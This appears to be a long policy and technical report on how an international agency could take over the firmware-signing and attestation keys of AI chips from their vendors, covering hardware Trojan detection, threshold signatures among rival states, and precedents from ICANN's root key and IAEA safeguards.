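A chip's maker may know enough to impersonate it. In OpenTitan's design, the maker installs a root key in each chip at the factory. The chip derives its first identity from that key and several other inputs:

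KDF(root key, gate secret, ROM hash, debug state, device number, hash of the fuse settings)

The maker knows the gate secret because it builds that value into the chip's logic before production. It can also work out the remaining inputs. If it recorded the root keys, it could compute any chip's private identity key and sign reports in that chip's name.

After manufacture, the chip hides its root key from all software. This protects the key from thieves, but no test on the finished chip can show whether a factory computer kept a copy. For new chips, the agency could send observers to the factory or ask for a design in which each chip generates its own secret. For existing chips, it needs a way to add a secret that the vendor has never seen, such as Caliptra's blank slots. OpenTitan adds a new secret seed when a chip changes owners, but according to its documentation, the seed is installed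 by the Silicon Creator, the party the agency wants to exclude.

Makers often keep a way to reopen a finished chip to find out why it failed. Anyone who can do this may be able to run code that secure boot would have blocked. OpenTitan's formula offers some protection because it uses the debug state to derive the chip's identity key. A chip in debug mode therefore has a different key, and its reports no longer match the one the inspectors recorded. The operator could still use the chip, but the agency would notice that the expected reports had stopped.

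Old firmware is dangerous if it has known bugs or lacks the agency's restrictions. A version counter blocks older releases, but before the handover the vendor could have signed a release with the highest possible version number and kept it. Neither the counter nor taking over the private key would block that release, but revoking the key would.

The operator could also switch firmware between two reports. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to catch this, including checks at random times, a counter that increases whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, and electricity meters that show whether the chip has been running continuously.

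### A chip that vouches for itself

Most of the agency's evidence that the vendor had given up control would come from the chips. After the handover, each GPU would send a signed report that it was running the agency's firmware and had revoked the vendor's keys. But the vendor wrote the ROM that loads this firmware, designed the circuits that read the fuses, and installed the secret that produces the report's signing key. A chip that the vendor still controlled could therefore send the same report.

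Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described the same problem in software. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had altered a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for the machine. His trick had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password that he knew.
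2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. So he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself.
3. He translated the altered source code once, installed the result, and removed both changes from the source.

The source code was now clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one still contained the back door. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. He added that such bugs get harder to find at lower levels of the machine, and that one in a processor's built-in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

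The vendor's ROM and earliest firmware in a GPU are in the same position as Thompson's compiler. The agency could check every line of its own firmware and still get a compromised chip, because the vendor's code handles that firmware first. Baker and colleagues make the same comparison, but think attestation should still catch less sophisticated tampering.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) shows how to detect Thompson's attack on compilers by using a second compiler that the tester has other reasons to trust. In the simplest case, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four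 compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate back door.

The method needs a trusted starting point that is independent of the suspect program. It can show that the program matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. With the vendor's source code, the agency could check firmware in a similar way by building it with its own tools and comparing the results. But a bit-for-bit match would not verify the chip that runs the firmware.

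The agency can reduce how much it has to trust the vendor, though. Once a chip runs the agency's firmware and has revoked the vendor's keys, the only vendor code left in the startup process is the ROM, a small program that is normally identical on every chip of the same revision. Baker and colleagues suggest taking chips apart to scan the memory that holds the earliest firmware. They also suggest that the two sides emulate a compliant startup together to produce reference values, so that neither has to accept the vendor's list. Even then, the agency would have to trust the vendor's circuits.

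### Looking at the silicon

Microscopes provide evidence that doesn't depend on a chip's own reports. In the best public test, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) compared four real chips with their design files to look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits.

One of the researchers had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so they altered the files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A red team changed ten logic cells (small groups of transistors that each perform one operation) per chip, or 40 out of 3,410,580 in all. A blue team, which didn't know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and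 used software to compare each cell with the files.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

(An earlier slide in Puschner and colleagues' presentation swaps the numbers of added and replaced cells.)

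The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes but also raised 517 false alarms, which people would have to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, and the team hoped that better images would prevent such misses.

Later work suggests that better images won't be enough. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found all 40 changes in the same pictures by comparing the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. But they also looked for cells that an attacker could swap without anyone noticing. In all four chips' cell libraries (the sets of standard cells that designers choose from), they found pairs that do different things but look almost the same. The 28-nanometer library had five pairs that their method couldn't tell apart. In most of these pairs,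 one cell gives the opposite output of the other.

To show why this matters, the researchers designed, but didn't manufacture, a version of a small open-source processor in which two swapped cells give every program the highest privileges. On such a chip, ordinary software could bypass secure boot or read secret keys. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. A designer could also avoid the problem in a new chip by not using nine types of cell, which would add only 0.013% to the area of the 28-nanometer design, but this can't be done for a GPU that already exists.

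AI chips have much smaller features than any of these. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made with a 4-nanometer-class process, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware in *SoK*. Only four dealt with FinFETs, the transistors used in these GPUs, which manufacturers adopted around 2012. None dealt with the newer type that arrived around 2022. They warn that, as a result, nobody can properly verify chips from current processes.

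Intelligence agencies may well be ahead of the published research. Karadağ and colleagues note that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that most practical use is in national security and supply-chain checks. But a government couldn't easily convince a rival with a secret method. Published methods have problems too, as the reviewers could reproduce the main results with only seven of the 30 tools and datasets that other researchers had released.

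Modern chips still have room for hidden circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometer process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Some weaknesses remained even in highly optimized layouts. The contest used only design files, so it doesn't show whether a microscope would have found the Trojans.

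Size is another obstacle. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph about one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip. At that rate, one layer of an 800-square-millimeter GPU would take one microscope about 3.3 years, and its smaller features would need sharper images. Baker and colleagues propose dividing the work among many microscopes and several copies of the chip, or scanning only the security processor. The second option requires much less imaging, but the inspectors would have to confirm that the security processor controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

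### How many chips should inspectors take apart?

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. By the formula in the migration example, a random sample of *n* chips misses an alteration in a fraction *f* of the fleet with probability:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To have a 95% chance of catching an alteration in 1% of the chips, the inspectors need 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> to be no more than 0.05:

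*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the exact number is 299 chips, not 300. At Epoch AI's prices for Blackwell GPUs, these would cost about $10 million to $13 million. Detecting an alteration in 0.1% of the fleet would take a sample of about 3,000 chips, costing roughly $100 million to $125 million. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, preferably after installation, so that nobody can steer them toward unaltered ones.

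If examiners recognize only a fraction *d* of the altered chips they see, the chance of a miss rises to (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *d* is one half, the required sample doubles to 598. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that examiners' chance of recognizing one altered chip is independent of whether they recognized the others. If the alteration uses a pair of cells that look identical, the examiners will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample won't help.

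Sampling works best against someone who diverts or modifies part of a shipment. A vendor that wanted lasting control over the whole fleet would have little reason to alter just 1% of it.

### Flaws in every chip

If the vendor put a hidden function into the original design, every chip has it, including any the inspectors examine. They still wouldn't detect it, because they look for differences between the chip and its design files, and here the two match.

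Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the original layout is free of back doors. Their studies address a dishonest factory or a tampered shipment. Dorschel et al. write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with practically no restrictions. A vendor that designs the chip and chooses who makes it is close to being such an attacker.

The agency would need the chip's design to look for a flaw built into it. Baker and colleagues describe a process in which the vendor discloses the relevant parts of the design, inspectors confirm that real chips match them, and experts then search the design for weaknesses. One way to check the match is to rerun the software that turns the design code into a layout. But this software doesn't always give the same result twice, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

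Searching for weaknesses is probably the hardest step because a deliberate flaw can look just like an honest mistake. The AI agents in *Mjolnir* found only half of the known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, and that code is open and much smaller than a GPU's design. Mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification could give more confidence, but they are difficult for complex designs.

Reviewing only a small part of the chip would be more realistic. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the security functions their own block, whose design the maker can publish for outside audits. They expect firmware on a proprietary chip to be harder to audit than firmware on a dedicated processor. Today's Nvidia GPUs have no such block with a published design, so outsiders can't rule out a hidden function in them.

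### When the inspected party has the chips

Even if the vendor has kept nothing, the data center's operator may be able to get a chip's keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post, describes two related attacks that researchers disclosed in September and October 2025. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected modes of processors.) Someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could extract signing keys from Intel's attestation system, then forge reports that passed the standard checks. Georgia Tech quotes press coverage of three new physical attacks, which reportedly raise questions about protections from Nvidia and AMD as well.

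An arms-control inspector can't assume, as a cloud customer often can, that the operator won't tamper with its own servers. The operator may be the party under inspection, with years of private access to the machines. A valid report then shows only that somebody has the key, not that the chip is intact or even that the chip produced the report.

Transferring the vendor's powers to an agency doesn't prevent forged reports. If an operator has extracted a device's key, a new certificate from the agency would make reports forged with that key look genuine. A forged report from the host processor would also mislead the agency about the GPUs, because Nvidia's protected mode on Hopper and Blackwell depends on that processor.

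The forum post's remedy is a separate, verifiable statement about who has physical control of the hardware and how they protect it from tampering. The agency would need seals, cameras and surprise visits, starting before it enrols the chips. Otherwise, the operator could extract a key beforehand and use a hidden computer to answer the inspectors in place of the real device.

The agency's register would limit the damage from an extracted key if it tied each key to one machine in a known location. An operator who extracted a key could then impersonate only that machine, and would have to tamper with another one to get a second key. A vendor that secretly kept a firmware signing key, however, could target every chip that still accepted it.

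## How could rival states share control of one signing key?

An agency that held the firmware signing key alone could do everything states had feared the vendor might do. A state that controlled or infiltrated the agency could sign firmware for every chip covered by the agreement. Rival states would therefore probably insist on splitting the key.

Rival states could use a threshold signature, so that the whole key never has to exist in one place. They could instead lock the key in one hardware security module that works only when several people present their cards, as the operators of the internet's root key do. But that module would contain the whole key, and the host country could attack it.

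### How a threshold signature works

In a threshold scheme, any *t* of *n* parties can sign together, but a smaller group learns nothing about the private key (Kao, 2026, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*). Many schemes use Shamir secret sharing, which relies on the fact that *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, just as two points determine a straight line. The private key *s* is the polynomial's value at zero, and each party holds the value at a different point. Any *t* parties could work out *s* from their values, but for *t* − 1 parties every value of *s* is still possible.

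The holders shouldn't pool their shares to sign, because whoever combined them would then have the key. With some algorithms they don't need to. A signature in EdDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, contains the number

*S* = *r* + *c* · *s*

where *r* is a secret number used only once and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. If the holders also have shares of *r*, holder *i* can publish

*S<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* + *c* · *s<sub>i</sub>*

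These values lie on a polynomial whose value at zero is *S*, so anyone can compute *S* from *t* of them. The result is an ordinary signature, which the chip can check against one public key without any new features. Real protocols add steps to stop dishonest holders from manipulating *r*.

If one party created the key and dealt out the shares, it could keep a copy. Distributed key generation removes the dealer:

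1. Each holder picks a random polynomial and privately sends every other holder one point on it.
2. Each holder adds up the points it has received and its own. The total is its share.
3. The private key is the sum of all the polynomials' values at zero, which nobody computes. The holders derive the public key from information that each of them publishes.

This creates a new public key, so a chip needs a spare slot to accept it. The vendor could instead split its existing key, which would work on any chip, but the vendor might keep a copy of the original key.

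### Which algorithms allow it?

The algorithms in a chip's boot ROM determine which schemes the states can use. Caliptra and OpenTitan both check ECDSA signatures, a type of elliptic-curve signature. Sharing an ECDSA key is harder than sharing an EdDSA key because the ECDSA signing formula multiplies two secrets, but Kao notes that engineers have deployed efficient protocols for doing so.

Control of an ML-DSA key, a post-quantum option that Caliptra supports, is harder to share. The signer produces a candidate signature, tests whether it would leak information about the key, and starts again if it would. Producing a usable signature takes about four or five attempts on average. The test uses the private key, so the holders have to run it jointly. Kao and Chang (2026) report in *TALUS* that schemes with few rounds of messages work only for a handful of parties, while Quorus, which supports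 larger groups, needs 16 to 29 rounds. The extra rounds would hardly matter for a firmware release that takes weeks to review.

Trust is a bigger problem. Kao and Chang's fully distributed scheme needs at least 2*t* − 1 holders for *t* of them to sign, so it allows 5-of-9 signing but not 7-of-9. Their other version allows any threshold but relies on a trusted enclave, and rival states would have to agree on who makes it. Kao's earlier scheme relies on a trusted dealer. Kao and Chang also limit each key to about 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384) signatures, because each signature leaks a little information. This is enough to sign firmware releases but not to sign a separate license for each chip.

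Keys for hash-based algorithms are the hardest to share. These algorithms include LMS, which Caliptra supports, and SLH-DSA, which OpenTitan's documents mention. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) say they don't expect anyone to find an efficient general way to share these keys. On a chip that requires both an elliptic-curve and a hash-based signature, states could share only the elliptic-curve key. But whoever held the hash-based key would have a veto, and could sign alone if a quantum computer broke the elliptic-curve algorithm.

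NIST, the US standards agency, had not published a threshold signature standard by late 2026. It had published a report in 2019, a roadmap in 2020 and draft notes on EdDSA in 2022. In January 2026, it asked researchers to submit schemes, including ones whose signatures pass the standard checks. By October, teams had presented 60 proposals to NIST, including several for ECDSA, three for ML-DSA and at least one for hash-based signatures. NIST expects to publish its first assessment in about 2027.

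### One shared signature or several separate ones?

States could also keep separate keys and use the *k*-of-*n* update rule from Petrie and Aarne, under which the chip itself counts the signatures. The pseudocode for this rule checks signatures one by one and ignores duplicates and signatures from unknown signers.

| | Threshold signature | Separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | One public key | A list of public keys and the number required |
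| What the chip must support | An ordinary signature check | Code that counts signatures |
| Algorithms | Those with a workable threshold scheme | Any |
| Can outsiders see who signed? | Not from the signature | Yes |
| How membership changes | The holders redistribute shares | Every chip needs a new list |
| Different rules for different updates | A separate key for each rule | The chip's code can apply them |

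Separate signatures are simpler and more transparent, so they are probably the better choice for a new chip. On an existing chip, an update could add code to count signatures, but the original key would remain valid, and only a threshold signature can protect that key.

### Nine shares and three groups

With *n* shares and a threshold of *t*, any *t* holders can sign and any *n* − *t* + 1 can block, because their refusal leaves only *t* − 1 others. Suppose two rival blocs, A and B, each have three of nine shares, and neutral states have the other three.

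| Threshold | Holders needed to block | What a bloc needs in order to sign | Can a bloc block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Two more holders, such as two neutrals | No |
| 6 | 4 | Three more, such as all the neutrals | No |
| 7 | 3 | Four more, including at least one from the rival bloc | Yes |

At *t* = 5, neither bloc can sign or block alone. But if bloc A persuades or bribes two neutral states to join it, it can sign anything, including firmware that slows down bloc B's chips. At *t* = 7, signing needs at least one holder from each of the three groups, so any group, including the neutrals, can block it.

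The number of holders needed to sign and the number needed to block always add up to *n* + 1, which is 10 here. Raising the threshold *t* by one means that capture takes one more holder and deadlock takes one fewer, so no choice of *t* protects against both.

Lost and stolen shares create the same trade-off. A bloc that wanted to sign alone would have to steal two shares at *t* = 5 and four at *t* = 7. But the key would become unusable after the loss of five shares at *t* = 5 and only three at *t* = 7.

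Bloc B also loses its veto at *t* = 7 if just one of its three holders defects, because bloc A and the neutrals then have enough signers. Requiring two signers from each group would fix this. Brandão and Peralta's call allows such rules in place of a plain threshold.

### An urgent patch

Suppose somebody finds a bug that lets operators turn off the logging in the agency's firmware. If each holder independently has a 90% chance of being ready to sign a patch within a day, the chance of getting enough signatures in that time is 99.9% when five are required (*t* = 5) and 94.7% when seven are required (*t* = 7). If one bloc refuses to sign, the chance falls to 88.6% at *t* = 5 and zero at *t* = 7.

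A bloc that refuses to sign a fix for a bug may be exploiting that bug itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that a state could secretly find a way around the restrictions and then block the fix, leaving it as the only state not bound by the rules.

A low threshold would make it easier to pass off a back door as an emergency patch. At *t* = 5, bloc A and two neutral states could sign such a patch before bloc B had finished reading it. But sending a patch to every holder for review would reveal the bug to every government while the chips were still vulnerable.

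### Revoking a key

A burned revocation fuse is permanent, unlike a withdrawn certificate, which verifiers can restore. At *t* = 5, bloc A and two neutrals could sign firmware that revokes the last accepted key on bloc B's chips. If they could get it installed, those chips would fail at the next restart. At *t* = 7, a bloc that had stolen an old vendor key could stop the others from revoking it.

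It would make sense to let five holders suspend a certificate for, say, 30 days but require seven to burn a fuse. With threshold signatures, this takes two keys, one for each threshold. The chip also needs a second key in case somebody steals enough shares of the first, because the thief and the agency could then both sign valid firmware.

### When a member leaves

The holders can replace a member by resharing, in which they jointly create new shares of the same private key and delete the old ones. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, but enough old shares together can still sign. If signing takes *t* = 5 shares and bloc A leaves with its three old ones, it can still sign with two other holders who secretly kept theirs.

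Resharing also needs at least *t* holders. At *t* = 5, the six holders outside bloc A can expel it. At *t* = 7, they need help from one of bloc A's holders to do so, and if all three of those holders withdraw, nobody can sign anything.

Expulsion also changes the balance among the remaining members. If six holders remain and five must sign, any two could block a signature. If only four must sign, bloc B could block alone and would need the help of only one neutral state to sign. A state considering the agreement would want to know what would happen to its chips if it were expelled. If the chips need regular updates to keep running, the remaining members could shut them down by excluding them from the updates.

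### The flexHEG proposals

The flexHEG authors, who proposed putting a second processor next to each AI chip, have worked out the most detailed approval rules. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), already suggested that several parties approve firmware and renew it periodically. Aarne and Petrie's basic version has three rules:

1. Every approver must sign each update. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could act together as one.
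2. Each update expires after a set time, and chips without a newer one lock.
3. If the approvers can't agree on an update, a majority of them can extend the current one.

In the nine-share example, the two blocs and the neutral group would each be one approver. Any of them could veto new rules, but two of them could keep the chips running under the old ones, so a deadlock over new rules would not shut down data centers.

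Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because they doubt that a major state would accept rules it couldn't block. Others could collude against it, for example by throttling a type of chip that mainly it used. (They put the number of votes needed to block at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

They raise most of the serious objections themselves. If the approvers must all agree, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are, and agreement may come too slowly for a fast-moving technology. If one approver could grant extensions, it could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old firmware in its own data centers. If extensions need a majority and there are only three approvers, two can threaten to let the third's chips expire.

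Chips could fall back to a limited mode on expiry that allows only small computations, so that a lapse would do less damage. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build at first. They add that nobody could patch a flaw in a permanent fallback mode without the users' cooperation.

The deepest objection is that rules enforced by chips could make cheating more rewarding. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals and set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If winning an AI race is worth *W*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and the side that defects first otherwise wins with probability *p*, then neither side gains by defecting when:

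*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, the agreement is stable if *p* is below about 74%. If *W* is 2, the limit drops to about 56%. When an agreement relies only on verification, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps *p* near one half. When the chips enforce the rules, a state that has found a bypass can get ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted, so *p* may be higher.

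The model is crude. For instance, it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which the authors concede is unrealistic. They still think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if verification is enough to address the risks. This favors transferring verification authority first, which is also technically easier.

### Emergency keys and public logs

An emergency key with a lower threshold could get around a deadlock if its powers were narrow enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest different quorums for different changes, such as a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. A chip can enforce that range, but it can't verify that new code is only a security fix. A safe emergency key could therefore tighten a limit or turn off a faulty feature, but it couldn't repair an unforeseen bug.

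The emergency key could instead sign any patch, but the patch would expire after two weeks unless the full quorum confirmed it. Two weeks might be long enough to steal a model or burn fuses, so the chip would have to block fuse-burning during that time.

States could also record every signature in a public log. This would help against double-dealing at *t* = 5, where one neutral holder could help both blocs sign conflicting firmware. But a log can't show that the code is harmless, and dishonest signers could leave their signatures out of it. As Petrie and Aarne point out, it is easy to prove that somebody signed an update but hard to prove that they didn't.

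Chips could refuse firmware that lacks proof that it was recorded in a log. But whoever ran the log would hold its key and could show different versions of the log to different states. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. They leave the details to future research.

### Who writes the code?

Sharing a key lets states approve code, but someone still has to write it. If bloc B has a veto but can't read the source code, it must either sign without knowing what the firmware does or refuse. Even if the agency held all nine shares, without the source code it could do little more than approve or reject what the vendor sent.

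If each holder had access to the source code, it could compile the firmware and compare the result with the proposed release before signing, but it would still need experts to look for back doors. Aarne and Petrie recommend that rivals design the system together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

Aarne and Petrie expect the firmware to need patches just to keep enforcing the original rules as AI technology changes. For today's GPUs, most of the people who could write those patches work for the vendor. Even after giving up every key, the vendor could stop the updates by refusing to write them, and its home government could order it to refuse.

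## What would an international agency need, and has one held such authority before?

An agency that held all four powers would run a technical service around the clock, and it would still need the vendor's engineers for some of the work. The three useful precedents are the internet's root zone, nuclear safeguards and the nuclear test ban. In each, an organization uses keys or signed data that suspicious governments have to rely on, but none of these organizations decides which firmware a commercial product will run.

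### The agency's daily work

The agency would need guarded sites in at least two countries for its signing keys, so that a fire or a hostile government could not stop it from signing. The root key for certificates could stay in storage, as in Nvidia's layered system. A chip like Caliptra has no such layers for firmware, so one of the agency's most valuable keys would have to be taken out of storage for every release, including urgent ones.

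The agency would also have to maintain the register of genuine chips by adding new chips, recording when owners sell or scrap old ones, and restoring certificates it has revoked by mistake.

The agency would have to decide whether to approve the reference values for each new driver or firmware version. For that it would need the source code, the tools that build it, and people who understand both. It would also have to work quickly, because if each approval took a month, data centers would have to choose between running unapproved firmware and going a month without security fixes.

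When someone reports a bug or a leaked key, the agency has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it can still trust reports from the affected chips, and get a fix written, signed and installed.

Finally, the agency would need protection from the states that host it. A host could seize equipment, obtain a court order or secretly give orders to staff who are its citizens. International organizations usually have legal immunity from the first two, but this protects them only while the host respects it. Splitting each key across countries is a better safeguard.

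| Duty | What the agency could do alone | What it would need the vendor's engineers for |
|---|---|---|
| Signing sites | Guard the keys and sign | The exact firmware format that each chip accepts |
| Certificates | Enrol chips by inspection, revoke certificates | The identity keys of new chips as they leave the factory |
| Reference values | Compile the code, compare hashes, publish a list | Source code, build tools and explanations |
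| Incident response | Take reports, suspend certificates | Diagnosis and most patches |
| Protection from host states | Split its keys, negotiate immunity | Nothing, but the vendor's home state could still give those engineers orders |

An agreement could require vendors to deposit their source code with the agency, which could also hire some of the vendors' engineers. That would help for a while, but each new generation of chips would bring new code that the agency's staff had not worked on.

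### Who holds the internet's root key?

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many also check digital signatures on the answers. The chain of signatures ends at one public key, the root zone's Key Signing Key, which resolvers store as their trust anchor.

ICANN, a nonprofit corporation in California, controls the private half of this root key. The work falls under a set of functions called IANA, which ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) carries out. The American company Verisign maintains the root zone itself and signs it with keys that it replaces every three months. The root key's main job is to sign Verisign's keys, usually at four ceremonies a year:

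1. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
2. Staff from ICANN and Verisign meet outside auditors and several "cryptographic officers" at one of two sites. Each site has seven officers, and at least three of them have to take part.
3. The officers help activate the hardware security module that stores the root key, and the module signs the file.

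The officers are volunteers from the technical community, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign can serve. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers and seven other people who hold shares for recovering the key from a backup. These 21 people come from 17 countries, and only three are listed under the United States. A representative listed under China has held a recovery share since 2010, and a Russian served as an officer from 2010 to 2023.

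ICANN's arrangement for the root key is probably the best existing example of people from rival countries jointly guarding one important key. IANA (2026) reported the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. But the officers who help guard the key represent themselves, not their governments, and the equipment stays in ICANN's facilities. The officers can watch ICANN and refuse to help, but they can't sign anything without ICANN.

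The ceremonies also depend on international travel. During the pandemic, ICANN switched from in-person to remote attendance. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a log of every ceremony, shows that ICANN also signed further in advance. Two ceremonies, in April 2020 and February 2021, together covered 18 months. An agency could do the same with chip licenses if a crisis closed borders, but chips would keep accepting those licenses even if the agency's members fell out in the meantime.

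ICANN also depends on a vendor, because it buys its security modules. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that ICANN created a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer's support for the modules had ended. ICANN switched to another manufacturer and generated a replacement key, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

### Two replacements of the root key

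ICANN has replaced the root key twice. The usual method resembles the final firmware update from a chip vendor, in that the old key authenticates the new one. ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone, signed with the old key. A resolver adds the new key to its trusted keys after observing it there for 30 days. Software makers also ship the new key in ordinary updates, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

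ICANN planned the first replacement of the root zone's key for October 2017. Some resolvers report which trust anchors they hold, and in the months beforehand these reports were confusing. Some listed keys that the root zone had never used, while other resolvers seemed to have the new key on one day and only the old one on another. ICANN and Verisign postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers and operators who had missed the new key. The replacement went through in October 2018 with only a few disruptions.

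ICANN replaced the key for the second time on October 11, 2026. About 500 days after ICANN published the new key, KSK-2024, more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted it. Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. It will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and plans to delete it in late April.

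Replacing the previous key with KSK-2024 will have taken three years, from the creation of the new key to the deletion of the old one. That is far too slow if a firmware key leaks, but an agency with a list of every chip could move faster than ICANN, which has to reach resolvers whose operators it doesn't know.

Even then, some verifiers will probably keep the old key. In July 2026, about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still had the root key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. This does no harm as long as nobody has a copy of the private key. But a chip vendor that kept a copy of the private key for its attestation root could still fool any verifier that hadn't removed the matching public key.

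### What changed hands in 2016?

Until 2016, the US government supervised ICANN's management of the root zone through a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. The contract arguably gave the US government more influence over the system than any other government had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*.

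NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would hand over its role to the "global multi-stakeholder community", which broadly means companies, governments, engineers and civil groups. Opponents asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, to stop the handover, and the court refused, according to NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016). The handover took two and a half years, ending when the contract expired on October 1, 2016.

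ICANN kept the root key, which it was already responsible for generating and signing with under NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract*. Verisign also kept its job, but now under a contract with ICANN (NTIA, 2016). The transition added PTI, a customer committee to monitor PTI's performance, and periodic reviews. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* notes that the plan left ICANN's legal jurisdiction unchanged.

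ICANN generated a new root key on October 27, less than four weeks after the contract ended, but the old key stayed in use for another two years. ICANN controlled both keys, so nobody had to prove that a former holder had kept no copy. An AI chip agency would face that problem.

The United States also kept considerable legal power over the root key. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires PTI to be a wholly US-owned corporation and to keep its primary operations and systems in the United States, with at least two sites there. In 2025, a member of the internet community asked ICANN to formally review whether one of the sites for the root key could be abroad. The team reviewing the contract at the time ruled comments on the security modules out of scope and passed them to the "relevant authorities", according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025).

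This would be a poor model for chips. A government that distrusts Nvidia because it is subject to American law would have the same reason to distrust an agency in California. And if the court in Galveston had ruled the other way, an American judge would have blocked a transfer that the American government wanted.

Other parts of the contract would be worth copying. PTI must apply its policies neutrally and keep serving customers in a contractual dispute with ICANN. An equivalent rule would stop the agency from revoking a country's certificates during a dispute over fees. PTI's operating staff may not publicly advocate policies about their work, which separates the people who run the system from the people who write its rules. PTI must also test its emergency plan every year and publish the results within 90 days.

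### Shared instruments in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with another part of the problem, which is how to trust a device that the inspected party can physically access. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), states declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check the declarations by measuring material on site, verifying facility layouts and using surveillance equipment.

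In some plants, the IAEA shares instruments with the operator or with a national or regional inspectorate, because two sets of equipment would cost more and get in the way. The IAEA must then confirm that the shared instruments produce genuine data, which it calls authentication. Inspectors can put the sensor and its electronics in a sealed case that shows tampering, and have the device sign its data as close to the sensor as possible. They can also test the instrument with their own reference material, or swap a component for one they have already examined. The operator can then use the readings but can't change the IAEA's copy without the IAEA noticing.

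Companies and national laboratories make the IAEA's monitoring equipment, often with money from member states, so the agency has to consider whether it can trust the manufacturer as well as the operator. But it writes the requirements, buys the instruments solely for monitoring, and can take them apart before installing them. The device that signs the data is also separate from the reactor or plant it monitors. An AI chip that attests to its own firmware, by contrast, is both the instrument and the object being inspected, and was not designed mainly for inspectors. The IAEA's practice is therefore a better guide to adding monitoring devices next to GPUs than to taking over the GPUs' keys.

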